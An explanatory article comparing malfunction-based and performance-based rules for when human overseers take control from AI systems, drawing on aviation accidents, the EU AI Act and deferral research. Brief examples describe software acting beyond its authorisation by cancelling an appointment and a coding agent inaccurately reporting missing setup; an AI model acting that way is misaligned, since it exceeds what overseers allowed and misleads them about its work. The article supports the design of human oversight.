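# When a human overseer should take control from an AI system: malfunction triggers and comparative performance triggers

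## The two rules and where they disagree

Under human oversight, an automated system does a task while a person watches it and has the power to step in. Process plants and airliners have worked this way for decades. Hospitals, carmakers and software companies now use human oversight for AI systems, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require it for high-risk systems once the duties for such systems take effect. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means continually comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervention is what the person does when the system falls short of that benchmark, from correcting a single output to halting the whole process.

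There are two obvious rules for when a human overseer should take control from an AI system. One is to take control only when the system malfunctions. The other is to take control whenever the overseer expects to do better than the system would. The two rules lead to the same action for most decisions, but the cases where they differ can include a large share of the avoidable errors.

### The terms

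An *overseer* is a person who watches an automated system and has the power to stop, correct or replace it. In a *takeover*, the overseer replaces the system's action or decision with their own, while in a *stop*, they halt the system and put nothing in its place. The *malfunction trigger* is the rule that the overseer takes control only when they or an alarm has detected a fault in the system. The *comparative trigger* is the rule that the overseer takes control whenever they expect to get a better result than the system would.

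The malfunction and comparative triggers can disagree about when a driver should take over from a self-parking car. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a driver who sees a group of preschool children coming and pauses the car, without taking over, until they have passed. The same driver might take over and park by hand if she notices that the car is about to roll onto the unprotected ground around a tree. Herrmann also mentions a fault, a dirty camera on the underside of the car. Under the malfunction trigger, the driver takes over because of the dirty camera but not because of the tree. Under the comparative trigger, she takes over at the tree, but she takes over for the dirty camera only if she can park better than the car can with a dirty camera.

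Whether the car malfunctions in the tree example depends on its design. If the maker designed the car to keep off planted ground, then rolling onto it is a malfunction. If not, the car is working as built, and the driver is concerned about something the car was not built to detect. So anyone who writes a malfunction trigger first has to write down what correct operation is. If a fault instead meant any case where the system does worse than a person would, the two rules would be identical, because the overseer would have to compare the system with a person before they could detect a fault.

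Shutting a system down needs separate treatment because it is often the easiest response. The psychologist Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automatic shutdown is the straightforward solution when shutting a process down is simple and costs little. An aircraft in flight doesn't have that option because a person or a machine has to keep flying it. The choice between the two triggers matters most in situations like this.

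Bainbridge also gave the classic description of the malfunction trigger. An operator in an automated plant monitors the automatic system and, if it isn't working correctly, calls a more experienced operator or takes over. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective: handover, where people take control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence; error detection, where they spot inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it; and synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either alone. Handover is close to the malfunction trigger, and synergy is roughly what someone who adopts the comparative trigger hopes for.

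Either rule can lead to two kinds of error. In a *missed takeover*, the overseer leaves the system in control but would have done better. A *needless takeover* doesn't improve on the result the system would have produced. Researchers who study decisions made with AI advice use a similar pair of terms, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). The pairs differ slightly because reliance measures depend on whether the system was right, whereas the comparative trigger also depends on whether the overseer would have been. For example, a doctor who rejects wrong advice and then makes an equally wrong diagnosis has not under-relied on the software, but the takeover was still needless.

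### Four combinations

Whether the system is faulty is a separate question from whether the overseer would make the decision at hand better, so there are four possible combinations. The two rules agree in two of them. If the system is sound and the overseer would do worse, both rules leave the system in control. If the system is faulty and the overseer would do better, both call for a takeover.

The two rules disagree when the system is working correctly but the overseer would make a better decision, usually because the overseer has information that the system lacks. Herrmann describes warehouse software that decides when to reorder goods, and argues that a person must be able to change the quantity or timing to fit the particular situation. Such a change can improve the order even when the software is working correctly, but an overseer who strictly followed the malfunction trigger would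 let the order go through unchanged.

The two rules also disagree when a faulty system would still outperform the overseer. Bainbridge's account of process operators gives two reasons to expect this. First, companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, so it can get somewhat worse and still be better. Second, the operator's skill decays with disuse. Bainbridge pointed out that a formerly experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may now be an inexperienced one, and may set the process swinging back and forth around its target on taking over. Since a takeover usually comes when something is wrong with the process, the operator also needs more skill than usual just when they have less. Similarly, a car with one dirty camera and several clean ones might still park better than a driver who has not reversed into a tight space for years.

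### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows how much these two combinations can matter. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, each either right or wrong, that fall into four groups.

| Group | Decisions | System's error rate | Overseer's error rate | Malfunction trigger | Comparative trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound system, overseer worse (ordinary cases) | 930 | 2% | 8% | Leave | Leave |
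| Sound system, overseer knows something it lacks | 50 | 30% | 10% | Leave | Take over |
| Faulty system, overseer better | 15 | 60% | 20% | Take over | Take over |
| Faulty system, overseer worse | 5 | 40% | 60% | Take over | Leave |

Multiplying the number of decisions in each group by the error rate of whoever is in control gives the expected number of errors.

| Group | No takeovers | Perfect malfunction trigger | Perfect comparative trigger |
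|---|---|---|---|
| 930 ordinary cases | 18.6 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| 50 sound, overseer better | 15.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| 15 faulty, overseer better | 9.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 faulty, overseer worse | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **44.6** | **39.6** | **28.6** |

The malfunction trigger prevents six errors on the faults where the overseer is better than the system, but adds one on the faults where the overseer is worse. The comparative trigger prevents the same six without adding one, and prevents ten more in the 50 cases where the system has no fault. So ten of the eleven errors that separate the rules occur when the system is working properly but the overseer would do better.

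This overseer is not good at the job overall. If they made all 1,000 decisions themselves, the expected number of errors would be 85.4, nearly twice the system's 44.6. Someone looking only at those averages would conclude that the overseer should keep their hands off. Yet taking over 65 well-chosen decisions removes more than a third of the system's errors. (The malfunction trigger also beats both the system alone and the overseer alone, so a team can reach what Gaube and colleagues call synergy under either rule.)

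A perfect comparative trigger picks the lower error rate in every group, so no other way of assigning whole groups can produce fewer errors, whatever the figures. The size of its advantage over a perfect malfunction trigger, however, depends entirely on the invented figures used here. Without the 50 cases in which the overseer knows something extra, the gap shrinks to a single error.

"Perfect" also has a limited meaning, since the overseer always knows which group a decision belongs to but cannot foresee which individual decisions the system will get wrong. In the 50 sound cases, the system would have been right 35 times, so at least 35 of those takeovers are needless even when the overseer follows the rule exactly. The case for taking over depends on the average across decisions of that kind.

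Two considerations favor the malfunction trigger. First, it needs only 20 takeovers where the comparative trigger needs 65, and the example assumes that the change of control itself causes no loss. In practice there is often such a loss, called a *handover cost*, through delay or a poor grasp of the situation. Second, Herrmann argues that intervention should be an exception, and that if users have to step in repeatedly, it would be more appropriate to reconfigure or replace the system. In the example, that means finding out what the overseer knows in those 50 cases and supplying it to the system. This seems right as a long-term policy, but it doesn't settle what the overseer should do in the meantime.

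### What the choice depends on

Overseers apply both rules imperfectly, so which rule works better in a given job depends on three measurable factors: how well people detect faults, how well they judge whether they would outperform the system, and how much harm a needless takeover does.

The idea of settling such questions by measurement is an old one. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed an expected-value criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should handle a failure-detection task. Its inputs are the miss rate and false-alarm rate of each candidate, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. If only mistakes carry a cost, the expected cost per case for either candidate is

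$$p\,m\,C_m + (1-p)\,f\,C_f$$

where $p$ is the probability of a failure, $m$ and $f$ are the rates of misses and false alarms, and $C_m$ and $C_f$ are what each mistake costs. Whoever has the lower figure should get the task. The same inputs determine where to set an alarm threshold. They are enough to evaluate a malfunction trigger, once the cost of a miss reflects what the overseer would have achieved by stepping in. They are not enough for a comparative trigger, which also requires error rates for both sides in cases where nothing has failed.

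*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on fault detection in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, a system that writes and edits code on request. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks participants could run but broke one of the requirements. Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. They readily identified faulty code when a failed check and a comment pointed to the problem. The rate for silent defects ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so 39% is not a general rate of human detection, but it can illustrate the effect of imperfect detection. If the overseer in the invented example caught 39% of faults of both kinds and never raised a false alarm, the malfunction trigger would leave about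 42.6 errors instead of 39.6 and lose most of its benefit.

Overseers' judgement of their own work looks no better in that study. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to resolve a silent defect, they had rated their confidence that the finished code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. This is different from confidence in outperforming the agent, but an overseer who is sure that a defective result is fine has no reason to take over under either rule.

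The comparative trigger also needs a signal that identifies the cases where the person would do better, and such a signal can be hard to find. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared the language model GPT-5-mini with people recruited online, on questions ranging from factual recall to spotting deception. The model answered 68.9% correctly, against 49.9% for the people's majority answers. On 8.9% of items the model was wrong and the people were right, so always choosing the correct answer when the two differed would have improved on the model alone by almost nine percentage points. Software that chose between the two answers by their stated confidence gained only 0.4 points. The model's confidence was distributed in much the same way over its right and wrong answers, so it was little help in identifying the errors. The choices were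 made by software rather than overseers, and a stronger model or more expert people would change the figures. Still, the experiment shows that people can have a real advantage that is almost unusable because there is no good way to identify where they have it.

Needless takeovers were common in one small study of robot supervision. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots during training and stepped in when they thought it necessary. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, according to a reference estimate of how good each action was, so roughly three to five corrections in ten were no improvement. How much this matters depends on the consequences of a needless takeover, which can range from a wasted second to an accident.

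The participants tended to intervene when the robot's progress stalled. A stall fits both rules, because it might be a fault or just a sign that a person could do the job faster. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports a similar mixture of reasons. Novices supervising a robot's navigation intervened at plain signs, such as the robot stopping. Experienced operators waited longer, then intervened for inefficiency as well as failure, and one admitted that the robot would probably have corrected itself if given more time. Some novices moved towards intervening for efficiency as they went on. These are people's own accounts of their reasons, but they suggest that overseers left to themselves drift between the rules, so an organisation that wants them to follow one rule will have to specify it.

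Overseers may also have an option that neither rule covers. In the running example of *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026), a coding agent tries to open a script at the wrong location, although its own earlier search had found the right one. The overseer can take control, let the work continue, or check the agent's later claims more carefully. Checking would have been worthwhile, since the agent later reported that a piece of setup was missing from code it had already inspected. Checking takes effort, but it lets the overseer wait for more evidence before deciding whether to take control.

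### Why people who watch reliable systems become complacent

In research on automation, complacency is the decline in monitoring that occurs when people come to depend on a system that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, links it to situations in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The automated task gets less attention because checking it so rarely reveals a fault. In the invented example, the system is sound in 980 of 1,000 decisions, so an overseer looking for faults would find nothing 49 times out of 50. A regular AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment told them, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

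Complacency involves more than laziness. Bainbridge cited experiments on the related problem of vigilance, which showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Automatic alarms help, but someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Plants have tried making operators keep a written log of readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

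A visible failure may restore attention, though perhaps not for long. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. The researchers treat this pattern as suggestive because the second group had only six people, and participants overall caught silent defects about as often after an obvious failure (40%) as before one (39%).

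Complacency weakens both rules, but the comparative trigger has less protection against it. An alarm can alert an inattentive overseer to a fault, but the 50 sound cases in the invented example contain no fault to detect. In those cases, the overseer must be following the decision closely enough to realise that they have information the system lacks. The comparative trigger prevents sixteen errors in the example, and ten of them are in these sound cases.

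## Writing a rule based on malfunction

There are at least five ways to define the fault in a malfunction trigger, and some make the rule much more like the comparative trigger than others do.

### Five definitions of a fault

Gaube and colleagues use the example of software that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. It highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of a bleed, and a radiologist reviews the result. The table applies five definitions of a fault to invented cases involving this kind of software.

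| Definition of a fault | Example | What the overseer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Component failure | Some of the images in a scan never reach the software | Whether the parts are working |
| Operation outside the intended conditions | The maker specified adult patients, and the patient is a child | The maker's list of conditions |
| Departure from specification | The maker promised that the software would flag 95% of bleeds, and it flags 85% | The specification, and results from many scans |
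| Unsafe output | The software gives a low probability for a scan with a visible bleed | The right answer, or something near it |
| Action beyond authorisation | Software with permission only to flag scans cancels a patient's follow-up appointment | What the hospital has allowed |

Component failure is the narrowest definition of malfunction and the easiest to check automatically. A program can check that every image has arrived, and the overseer does not need to form an opinion about the patient. The engineering body SAE International defines system failure in automated cars similarly.

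Under the second definition, a system malfunctions when it handles a case its maker didn't design it for, even if every part is working. The overseer can often check this against the provider's instructions. The EU's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose to include the "specific context and conditions of use" in those instructions, according to the definitions attached to *Recital 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The second definition catches some of the cases in which the overseer has information the system lacks, since makers often leave out unusual cases, but it also catches cases the software would have handled well.

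A departure from specification can be impossible to see in a single case. If the maker promised that the system would flag 95% of bleeds, one missed bleed is consistent with that promise, and telling 95% from 85% takes a review of many scans. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, where someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, where someone watches performance over days or weeks and recalibrates or retrains the system. Detecting this kind of fault is a job for systemic oversight, so a rule should not assign it to the radiologist on duty.

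A malfunction trigger that includes unsafe output starts to resemble a comparative trigger. The radiologist can only recognise a wrongly reassuring score by reading the scan herself and trusting her own answer over the software's. She is then comparing herself with the system, but only for errors serious enough to cause harm. California's reporting rule for automated test cars likewise covers both technical failures and cases where safety required the driver to take over.

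A malfunction rule can also cover actions the system wasn't authorised to take. If the software cancels an appointment without permission, that is a fault, even though the decision may have been good, perhaps better than the one the staff would have made. The overseer needs to know what the software is permitted to do, but doesn't need to compare anyone's performance. This definition matters most for software agents, and some developers use a classifier to screen an agent's actions for such breaches.

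In the invented example from the previous section, a wider definition of malfunction could close most of the gap between the two triggers. The malfunction trigger left 39.6 errors and the comparative trigger 28.6, mainly because of the 50 sound decisions in which the overseer knew something extra. If 20 of those 50 lay outside the intended conditions, the second definition would count them as faults, and taking them over would reduce the malfunction trigger's total to 35.6. A definition wide enough to cover all 50 would reduce it to 29.6.

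Widening the definition of malfunction cannot remove the last error. That error comes from the five faulty decisions in which the overseer does worse than the system, and a wider definition can only add takeovers. To remove it, the rule would need an exception under which the overseer leaves some faulty systems in control.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act contains elements of both rules. *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, gives the current text, including amendments up to 27 July 2026. Paragraph 4 requires a high-risk system to be supplied to the organisation using it in a form that enables the overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

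Under point (a), overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". This wording fits the malfunction trigger but takes a broad view of what counts as a fault, since a system can perform unexpectedly when nothing in it is broken. Under point (b), overseers must be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, and under point (c), they must be able to interpret its output correctly.

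Under point (d), overseers must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The point does not mention faults, so a doctor can use this power to reject a reasonable recommendation because of something the patient has just told her. The comparative trigger would be impossible without this power. Point (e) adds the power to intervene in the system's operation or to halt it in a safe state, through a stop button or something similar.

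All five points describe what overseers must be able to do, but not when they should do it. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, comes closer to specifying when. It calls for mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene" to avoid negative consequences or risks, or to stop the system if it doesn't perform as intended. The recital therefore links stopping to malfunction, and other interventions to preventing harm. This division is sensible, but someone else still has to write the actual rule.

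A hospital might give its staff an override button and tell them to use it only for faults. The wording seems to leave some room for this because it concerns what overseers are able to do. But a flat ban on overriding a system that is working properly would fit badly with a power to decide "in any particular situation". A more cautious rule would require staff to act on faults they detect and let them decide on other overrides, perhaps with a duty to record the reason.

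Two other paragraphs limit what a rule-writer can take from the article. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, so an override that only saves money is outside that purpose even if point (d) permits it. Paragraph 5 uses neither trigger. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm each identification before anyone acts on it, whether or not anyone suspects a fault. There are some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

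Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, criticised paragraph 4 as a loose collection of items at very different levels of abstraction. It includes both a stop button, which is concrete, and a proper understanding of the system's limitations, which could mean almost anything. They expected technical standards to settle some of the uncertainty and courts the rest. The standards have been slow to arrive. Guidance from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), described the relevant European standard, prEN 18229-1, as still under development in December 2025.

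The oversight duties do not apply yet because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The five points are the same ones that Sterz and colleagues analysed in 2024.

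### How sure to be before taking over

An overseer rarely knows for certain that a system is faulty. They have an alarm, or an odd-looking output, and some probability $p$ that a fault lies behind it. Let $B$ be the average gain from taking over when there is a real fault, and $C$ the average loss from taking over when there isn't. The expected gain from taking over is then

$$pB - (1-p)C$$

This is positive when

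$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If a takeover helps as much in a real fault as it hurts in a false alarm, the overseer should take over when a fault is more likely than not. If it helps nine times as much as it hurts, the overseer should take over when the chance of a fault is above 10%.

The figures in the invented example give a threshold of about 16%. Taking over all 20 faulty decisions prevents six errors and adds one, a net gain of five, so $B$ is 0.25 errors per takeover. Taking over all 980 sound decisions would add 55.8 errors in the ordinary cases and prevent 10 in the cases where the overseer knows more. That is a net loss of 45.8, so $C$ is about 0.047. (This assumes that false alarms fall evenly across the sound decisions. If they cluster in the cases where the overseer knows more, $C$ is lower.)

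The calculation should also include the harm caused by the handover itself. This harm reduces $B$ and increases $C$ by the same amount, so it raises the threshold. If every change of control in the example caused an extra 0.05 errors, the threshold would roughly double, to 33%.

Even a good alarm can fall short of thresholds like these when faults are rare. Suppose that 1 case in 1,000 has a fault, and that the alarm sounds in 90% of faulty cases and 1% of sound ones. In 100,000 cases, the expected numbers are:

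| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No fault | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | **1,089** | **98,911** | **100,000** |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real. This is because there are 999 sound cases for every faulty one, so even a 1% false alarm rate produces many more false alarms than real ones. With $B$ and $C$ as in the invented example, an overseer who took over at every alarm would prevent 22.5 errors and cause about 47, so ignoring the alarm would lead to fewer errors.

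An 8% chance justifies a takeover only if the gain from a needed takeover is at least 11 times the loss from an unneeded one. That might well be true of an explosion alarm, where a false alarm stops production for an hour. It is much less likely to be true of software that screens loan applications.

The share of real alarms also depends on how reliable the system is. If 20 cases in 1,000 had faults, as in the invented example, 65% of the alarms from the same detector would be real. Improving the system without changing the detector therefore makes each alarm less likely to be real, and a rule written for the old version may no longer be right. Whoever writes a malfunction trigger should recalculate the threshold after a major update.

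One remedy is to run a second check before any takeover. If the check were as accurate as the alarm and independent of it, about 89% of the cases that both flagged would be real faults. However, the two together would catch 81% of faults instead of 90%, and the second check takes time. Independence is also hard to achieve, because a second check often uses the same data as the alarm and can make the same mistake.

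### The case for a fixed rule

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. TCAS first warns a crew about nearby traffic. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, and coordinates with the other aircraft so that the two crews get opposite instructions.

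*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision. The controller noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds after he began speaking, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. A copilot on the Tupolev pointed out the TCAS instruction, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who didn't know about the TCAS instructions, told the Tupolev again to descend. The Tupolev kept descending, and so did the Boeing, whose crew was following TCAS.

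Simulations showed that the first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. But the rules at the time did not clearly require crews to follow them. Under guidance from the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), nothing in its procedures should stop pilots from "exercising their best judgement and full authority" in resolving a traffic conflict. The Tupolev's operations manual treated the controller's instructions as the more important safeguard.

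The "best judgement" wording is close to a comparative trigger, and the BFU rejected it. The investigators accepted that the pilot should in principle have the final say, but argued that he has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". In October 2002 they recommended that pilots follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says, unless complying is too dangerous. ICAO changed its rules in November 2003 to give advisories precedence over controllers' instructions, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, allows exceptions only for fundamentals such as avoiding the ground.

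The new rule has the main practical advantages of a malfunction trigger, although it isn't a pure one. Its exception covers dangerous instructions, which are faults under the unsafe-output definition, and TCAS advises pilots rather than flying the aircraft. Investigators can audit the rule. The recorders on the two aircraft let the BFU establish, second by second, which crew had followed its advisory, without guessing how the pilots rated their own judgement. Instructors can also teach the rule, because the pilot flying must disconnect the autopilot and begin the climb or descent within five seconds, which can be timed in a simulator.

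The same advantages apply outside aviation. Gaube and colleagues distinguish interventions that a policy sets in advance from those that overseers work out at the time, using their professional expertise. An auditor can check the first kind against a log of alarms and responses. To audit the second kind, they would have to reconstruct what the overseer knew and judge whether the decision was reasonable. However, a log shows only that people followed the rule, not that the rule improved anything. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on the AI Act, describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A malfunction trigger does well on the checklists, which could tempt an organisation to skip the experiments.

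A malfunction trigger also spares overseers from having to judge their own ability. This helps because people can be poor judges of it. Sterz and colleagues note that some people override accurate outputs because they trust the system too little or are too confident in themselves. But the benefit shrinks as the definition of a fault widens. If faults include unsafe outputs, a radiologist has to rely on her own reading of the scan to spot them, so her confidence in that reading matters again.

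Überlingen is weaker evidence that machines have better judgement than it first appears. The BFU concluded that the controller's late instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Either plan would have worked alone, and the disaster came from combining them. Much of the new rule's value comes from letting each crew rely on the other to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. A doctor who overrides diagnostic software doesn't disrupt any such coordination, so this part of the argument doesn't apply to her.

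### Where the rule fails

A malfunction trigger doesn't cover errors that occur without any sign of a fault. For example, the TCAS advisories at Überlingen followed the system's design, and the Boeing's crew obeyed them. But obeying the advisory to descend faster reduced the vertical gap between the two aircraft. TCAS could reverse an advisory, but the situation didn't meet its designers' conditions for a reversal. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident, and a later analysis found that it would have produced a reversal and enough separation if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

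An overseer who defined faults narrowly would have had no reason to intervene there. A comparative trigger would probably not have helped either, because the Boeing's crew had no better information than TCAS about what the other aircraft would do. Some errors can be prevented only by changing the system, not by any rule for the person on duty.

Signs of trouble in an AI system can also drift over time or appear only in aggregate, as Gaube and colleagues point out. A hiring tool might mark down one group by a few points on average while giving each applicant a score too plausible to set off an alarm. An organisation can widen its malfunction trigger by having someone check results against a set limit every month, but that protects future applicants and comes too late for those the tool has already rejected.

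The opposite problem arises when the fault is real and the person handles it badly. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French investigation agency, says ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected, leaving two copilots to fly by hand while the captain was out of the cockpit.

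The copilots' control inputs destabilised the aircraft's flight path. They didn't connect the loss of reliable speed readings with the procedure for that situation, and they never recognised that the aircraft had stalled (its wings had stopped producing enough lift). The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already in the stall. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the first false readings, and everyone on board died. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* reports that a stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds and that neither copilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude.

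The malfunction trigger detected a real fault and immediately transferred control to the crew. The threshold formula would also have supported the takeover, because the probability of a fault was close to 1 and any positive value of $B$ would have been enough. The mistake was to assume that $B$ was positive for this crew in these conditions.

The accident doesn't prove that the autopilot would have done better, because nobody knows how it would have flown with false speed readings. It was also designed to disconnect for good reason. A comparative trigger would have been of little use to the copilots, because the autopilot had already disconnected and one of them had to fly the aircraft.

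Air France 447 shows that a malfunction trigger is incomplete if it specifies only when to take control. For each foreseeable fault, the rule also has to name the procedure to follow, and overseers have to practise both recognising the fault and carrying out the procedure. The crew had a procedure for unreliable airspeed but never connected it with the fault they faced. The BEA issued 41 safety recommendations, on subjects including pilot training, flight simulators and cockpit design.

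## Writing a rule based on who will do better

The comparative trigger is easiest to state as an inequality. The overseer takes over when

$$E[L_S \mid x] - E[L_O \mid x] > h$$

$L_S$ is the loss if the system stays in control, $L_O$ is the loss if the overseer acts instead, and $h$ is the loss added by the handover itself. The variable $x$ is everything the overseer can see when deciding, and each $E$ is an average over all the cases that would look the same to them. So the overseer takes over when they expect to reduce the loss by more than the handover adds.

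If all errors are equally bad, the loss can be a simple count of them, but usually some are worse than others. *MILE* (2025), a paper on robots that learn from human corrections, gives the example that people are more likely to step in when a robot is handling a glass jar than when a mistake would do less damage.

In the invented example, the overseer would make 0.20 fewer errors per decision than the AI in the 50 sound cases where they have extra information, and 0.40 fewer in the 15 faulty cases where they are better. If each handover adds 0.05 errors, taking over still reduces errors in both groups. The comparative trigger then leads to about 31.9 errors in total, against 40.6 for the malfunction trigger. If each handover adds more than 0.20 errors, the overseer should leave the 50 sound cases alone, and the comparative trigger calls for 15 takeovers, fewer than the malfunction trigger's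 20.

Sometimes the overseer's time is limited. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) proves that when software may consult a person on only a fixed share of cases, the best policy is to consult them when the expected gain exceeds a threshold set just high enough to stay within the limit. The same reasoning applies to takeovers. If the overseer in the example has time for only 20, they should take the 15 faulty cases where they are better and five of the 50 sound ones, which leaves 37.6 errors. The malfunction trigger also uses 20 takeovers but leaves 39.6 errors, so the comparative trigger's advantage doesn't come only from intervening more often.

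### Who estimates each term

The developer can estimate the system's average loss from tests, and the organisation using the system can repeat the tests on its own cases. But these averages leave out whatever the overseer can see and the system can't, so the overseer has to adjust them, which requires a good idea of what the system is about to do. *MILE* models a person who must decide whether to intervene before seeing the robot's action, and who therefore compares their own action with the one they expect from the robot. Someone with the wrong expectation will take over at the wrong times even if they know their own ability perfectly. This is a particular risk after a software update, because the overseer's expectations come from the old version.

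The overseer's confidence is the easiest way to estimate how well they would do, but people often misjudge their advantage over the AI. Their record on similar cases is better evidence, provided it isn't limited to cases they chose to take over. If they took over only when the answer seemed obvious, the record will make them look better than they are.

The organisation is best placed to estimate how much a handover worsens human performance. It could use a simulator to compare how people perform after taking over partway through a task with how they perform when in control from the start.

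A further difficulty with both losses is that nobody sees what the overseer or the system would have achieved when the other was in control. A fair comparison needs cases that both have answered.

### Deciding by case or by class

An organisation can let the overseer judge in each case whether the human or the AI will do better, or it can decide in advance for whole classes of cases. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes people who might let an AI agent book their personal travel but never their business travel, because business trips depend on company guidelines and the traveller's itinerary. A traveller who decides by type of trip doesn't have to judge the agent for every booking.

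The main advantage of deciding by class is that the organisation can use data. Suppose the system and the overseer each answer 50 cases of one class, and the system gets 30% wrong while the overseer gets 10% wrong. The gap is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A class rule is also easy to teach and audit, for the same reasons a malfunction trigger is.

However, rare classes of cases give too little data to tell who should be in control. In the invented example, the gap on the five faulty cases where the overseer does worse would be only about 0.6 standard errors.

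Classes can also go out of date, so one that looks useful in last year's records may not be useful now. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) tested a common way of choosing cases for intervention, by training a classifier to recognise "exceptional" cases where a model made large errors. The classifier's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random exceptional case above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On film ratings, the AUC was 0.71 on the training data and 0.61 to 0.62 on new data that differed from it. Classifiers usually do somewhat worse on new data, so the change in the data may not explain the whole fall. Doku recommends checking any such rule on held-out data before using it.

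An overseer who decides case by case can use information that nobody anticipated, such as something a patient has just told her doctor. This approach also relies on the overseer to judge, often under time pressure, whether they would do better than the AI. But it differs less from following a rule than it seems to. Greenwood and colleagues point out that a person has to treat cases alike if they can't tell them apart. An overseer who decides case by case therefore still sorts cases into classes, but finer ones that nobody has written down.

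A sensible compromise is to set a default for each class and let overseers depart from it if they record why. If the same reason keeps appearing, the organisation can test the cases it applies to as a new class.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a method of training software to make the comparison itself, then either answer a case or pass it to a person. The software, rather than the overseer, initiates the handover, but the inequality is the same.

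Earlier software that could decline to answer did so based only on its own uncertainty. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argued that the decision should also depend on how well the person would do. In their example, a melanoma detector is very inaccurate on non-pigmented melanomas, but it should answer despite its uncertainty if the doctor would be even less accurate on them. They showed that the older approach is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is the same for every input.

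Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a version that later researchers have built on. It works as follows:

1. Collect cases that include the information available to the software, the correct answer and the expert's answer.
2. Train a model to score every possible answer, plus the option "defer". In each case, training pushes up the score of the correct answer. It pushes up the score of "defer" only if the expert was right.
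3. Score each new case. If "defer" scores highest, send the case to the expert. Otherwise, use the highest-scoring answer.

For each training case, the model minimises

$$-\log p_y - \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, $m$ is the expert's answer, and the $p$ values are the scores converted into shares that add up to 1. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise.

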